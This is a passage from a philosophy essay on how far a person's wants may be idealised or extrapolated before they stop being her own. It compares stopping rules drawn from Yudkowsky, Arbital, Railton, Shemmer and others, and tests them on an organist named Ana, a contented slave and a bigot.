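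It is also unclear whether the part of a person that makes rules should control the rest. Arbital lists greater self-control among the improvements that extrapolation should make, and notes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which.

### Discounting advice from distant selves

Yudkowsky's rule for friends sets a fixed limit, but his proposal for humankind does not. The proposal gives an extrapolated want less weight the more distant it is, and the weight falls much faster for instructions than for warnings. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80 per cent probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

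He gives no formula. As an illustration, suppose an instruction loses half its remaining force with each unit of distance and a warning loses a tenth. At five units, the instruction would have about 3 per cent of its original force and the warning about 59 per cent.

Heeding distant selves' warnings but not their instructions seems sensible when obeying a mistaken instruction would be worse than obeying a mistaken warning. If the distant selves are wrong about cheesecake, keeping it does us little harm, whereas devoting a life to it would do a great deal. This approach also lets us learn something from a self that we would never trust to run our lives.

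People can often phrase the same advice as either an instruction or a warning. "Leave the church" is an instruction, but "Don't spend your life in the church, because you will regret it" sounds like a warning. Yudkowsky's distinction depends on more than wording, because a warning rules out a narrow range of possible futures, while an instruction steers people into one. But remaining the organist of one village church is also a very narrow range of Ana's possible futures. If we only counted futures, a distant self could easily veto the only one she wants. To prevent this, we would have to measure how much each future matters to today's Ana, and a warning against the life she cares about most would then need nearly as much support as an instruction.

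### Keeping her options apart

Under the remaining rule, a general description may replace a person's want only while it ranks her options in the same order as she does. This is a stricter form of Ruthenis's condition that simplified values should lead to the same actions as the original ones.

One of Arbital's examples shows why such a rule is useful. A friend asks for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring him that. Arbital presents this as adding information, but you have also redescribed his want, perhaps as a want for a cold, sweet drink. That description works if the only choice is lemonade or nothing. If there is also grape juice, which he hates, the description fits both drinks, so you can't use it to choose between them. If he needed the orange juice for a cake, the description was wrong from the start.

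In another example, Arbital says a helper would be unhelpful if they gave a vegetarian pepperoni pizza because it would taste best to them. The vegetarian ranks pepperoni last, even though it ranks first on taste. A helper could make this mistake even with complete information, so the rules about idealisation may not prevent it.

But the test also preserves a person's errors. If Ana rejects the keyboard because she remembers a tinny one from her childhood, any description that ranks the options as she does will rank the keyboard too low. We would need another rule to correct her mistake before applying this one. The test may be too strict, since a person with a slight preference between two almost identical keyboards would block nearly every general description. We could ignore slight preferences, but we would then have to decide what counts as slight.

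### The rules applied to Ana

The table shows how each rule applies to the more general descriptions of Ana's want to play and to the four stages of her idealisation. Stages 1 and 2 concern the renewed post and the bus times, stage 3 the loss of her faith, and stage 4 her far greater intelligence.

| Stopping rule | Stages 1 and 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Restating "play this organ in this church" |
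|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only mistakes | Yes | Only if her faith is mistaken | No | No, if she wants exactly that for its own sake |
| Stop at ready agreement | Yes | No | No | Perhaps as far as "make sacred music" |
| Require that it could move her | Yes | Railton: yes. Rosati: only if today's Ana respects that standpoint | Railton: probably. Rosati: only if today's Ana respects that standpoint | Any version that would engage her, perhaps even "have a rewarding activity" |
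| Require advice that the adviser could justify | Yes | Only for reasons that Ana or someone she trusts could follow | The same, which leaves very little | Only if the new version serves what she already wants |
| Follow her meta-preferences | Presumably | Unclear if she wants both to face the truth and to keep her faith | Unclear, as she has probably never considered it | Not as far as "have a rewarding activity", which she rejects |
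| Discount with distance | Nearly full weight | Some weight for warnings, little for instructions | Warnings only | No verdict |
| Keep her options apart | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | "Make sacred music" if the alternative is a garden centre, but not if it is the keyboard |

The six idealisation rules agree on stages 1 and 2, so someone who wants to help Ana with the parish accounts or the bus timetable doesn't have to choose between the rules.

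Most of the disagreement is about stage 3, where it also matters how Ana lost her faith. If she found a mistake that she could explain to today's Ana, the correction is legitimate even on some of the cautious rules, and the distance is probably medium. If the other lives wore her faith away, there is no mistake to correct and no justification she could give today's Ana. Her new outlook is also further away in Yudkowsky's sense because she did not reach it by firm steps, even though today's Ana could understand it perfectly well.

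### The contented slave and the bigot

Caution looks attractive in Ana's case because she has a good life to protect. Now suppose a man born into slavery is content, and says he would rather stay when someone tells him he could be free. If he were freed, he would be very glad of it within a year.

Correcting a contented slave's mistakes might well be enough to make him want freedom. He may want to see his children grow up without realising that his master could sell them. Slavery threatens so many things people already want that few slaves would remain content if they knew all the facts. But suppose a slave knows that his master will never sell anyone. The cautious rule then leaves his preference for slavery unchanged. So does the rule about ready agreement, since he has already declined an offer of freedom. An adviser could recommend freedom only by appealing to something the slave already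 wants, and if he is proud of his obedience, his meta-preferences also favour slavery.

None of this would entitle anyone to keep him enslaved. Slavery wrongs him even if he enjoys it, because nobody has a right to own him. But a theory of what is good for people seems seriously flawed if it implies that nothing would be better for him than remaining a slave.

On Hawkins's view, freedom could be his best choice even if nothing about it moves him now, because he would respond to it once he had it. But the same reasoning applies to Martha, her example of an artist with recurring depression who suspects that her work draws on it. A drug would end the depressions and slightly alter her personality. She would be much less creative, but could have healthy relationships and succeed at other things. If, as Hawkins supposes, life with the drug would contain more good overall, Martha has most reason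 to take it, although she may not be able to identify with the woman she would become.

Many people will want to free the slave and leave Martha to her painting. The obvious difference is that people trained the slave to be content for their own profit, and nobody did this to Martha. But under all seven rules, where a person's wants came from matters only if she herself cares about it.

The other hard case is a bigot who would stop hating if he knew the facts. Arbital describes a milder version, in which someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of kindness. If he could see a printout of the emotions driving him, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change his mind. He presumably already thinks bitterness is a bad reason for a law, so he only needs to be corrected about his own motives.

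A harder case is Shemmer's bigot, whose hatred of gay people consists mainly of deep emotional reactions, not false beliefs. His fully informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, and now respects gay people and wants to move to San Francisco. If the bigot heard about this, he would conclude that his informed self had been bewitched or had gone out of his mind. Shemmer thinks his readers will agree that the bigot would be better off without his prejudice. But the informed self can't justify the change to him, so on Shemmer's version of the theory, losing the prejudice can't count as good for him.

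We might therefore want to let advisers appeal to experiences that they can't justify, but another of Shemmer's cases shows the danger. A gay man's informed self has tried a relationship with a woman and now feels disgust at relationships between men. The informed self claims that his new delight is of a kind the actual man has felt before and would very much like to feel again. Nobody can check this, so the demand for justification rules out his advice, just as it rules out the advice to the bigot. Anyone who wants to admit the advice in one case and not the other is probably relying on a belief that the bigot improved and the gay man did not, which may be correct but does not come from a rule about how far to idealise.

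Meta-preferences also give mixed results. They help with Fred, who hopes to hate nobody, but a bigot who is proud of his hatred might forbid any idealisation that threatened it. Discounting does a little better, since even a distant self's warning against hurting the neighbours would still count for a lot.

### Keeping the errors or losing the person

Rules that stay close to the actual person leave the slave in service and let Shemmer's bigot go on hating, while rules that go far enough to help both men may also take away Martha's art and Ana's faith. This conflict follows from Loeb's two ideas, that a person's good depends on motives that are her own and that it depends on motives improved by information.

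The conflict is especially serious for subjectivists because, as Sobel stresses, they think a person's desires make things good for her and don't just track what is good. If the idealisation has replaced the person, the desires it produces are not hers, so on this view they can't make anything good for her.

Combining the rules does not remove the conflict. If a want must pass two rules, we stop at whichever limit comes first and keep more of the person's errors. If passing either is enough, we go on to the later limit and risk ending with wants that are less her own. Discounting avoids choosing a single limit by giving distant selves some weight, but a weight large enough to make the contented slave's idealised preferences favour freedom may also make Ana's favour leaving the church. The idealised selves in both cases may rely on experiences they can't explain to the people they advise.

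### Whether the limit can be vague

Most of these rules have unclear boundaries. People agree more or less readily, and there is no exact point at which an explanation becomes an education. Shemmer would count this against a theory that defines a person's good by a procedure. Such a theory has no independent description of what is good for Ana, so if the procedure has no definite result, the theory doesn't settle what her good is. He allows that more than one outcome might be part of her good, but he wants a definite answer about what her adviser would want.

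He is right that a procedure should give clear answers in clear cases. But a person's character changes gradually, and it would be strange if a precise amount of change separated her own preferences from someone else's. A rule allowing Ana exactly 1,000 hours of reflection would be precise, but nobody would believe that her idealised self stopped speaking for her after one more hour. Yudkowsky calls his own measures ad hoc and expects better principles to replace them, but his three grades are useful even without precise boundaries.

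Vagueness matters more when someone has to make a decision in the unclear area. Whether Ana should stay in the church depends on stage 3, where the rules conflict and several give no clear verdict, so there may be no fact about whether leaving would be good for her. A subjectivist can accept this, since on that view a person's good depends on her attitudes, which are often indefinite. It is harder for Ana to accept because she still has to decide whether to play on Sunday.

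Anyone acting for her can at least decide in advance what to do when the answer is unclear. If people's wants become too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences go in a circle. If the answer varied wildly with how the circle was explained, the helper could ask the person to choose from all three at once, or give them the topping they would most enjoy. The helper could also let them choose their own toppings and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

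For Ana, the last of these would mean correcting the rumour about her post, showing her the bus times and leaving the question of her faith to her. That fits Carlsmith's view that a person must partly decide what to value. This stopping point works less well for the contented slave, because he remains a slave while his helpers leave the question open.
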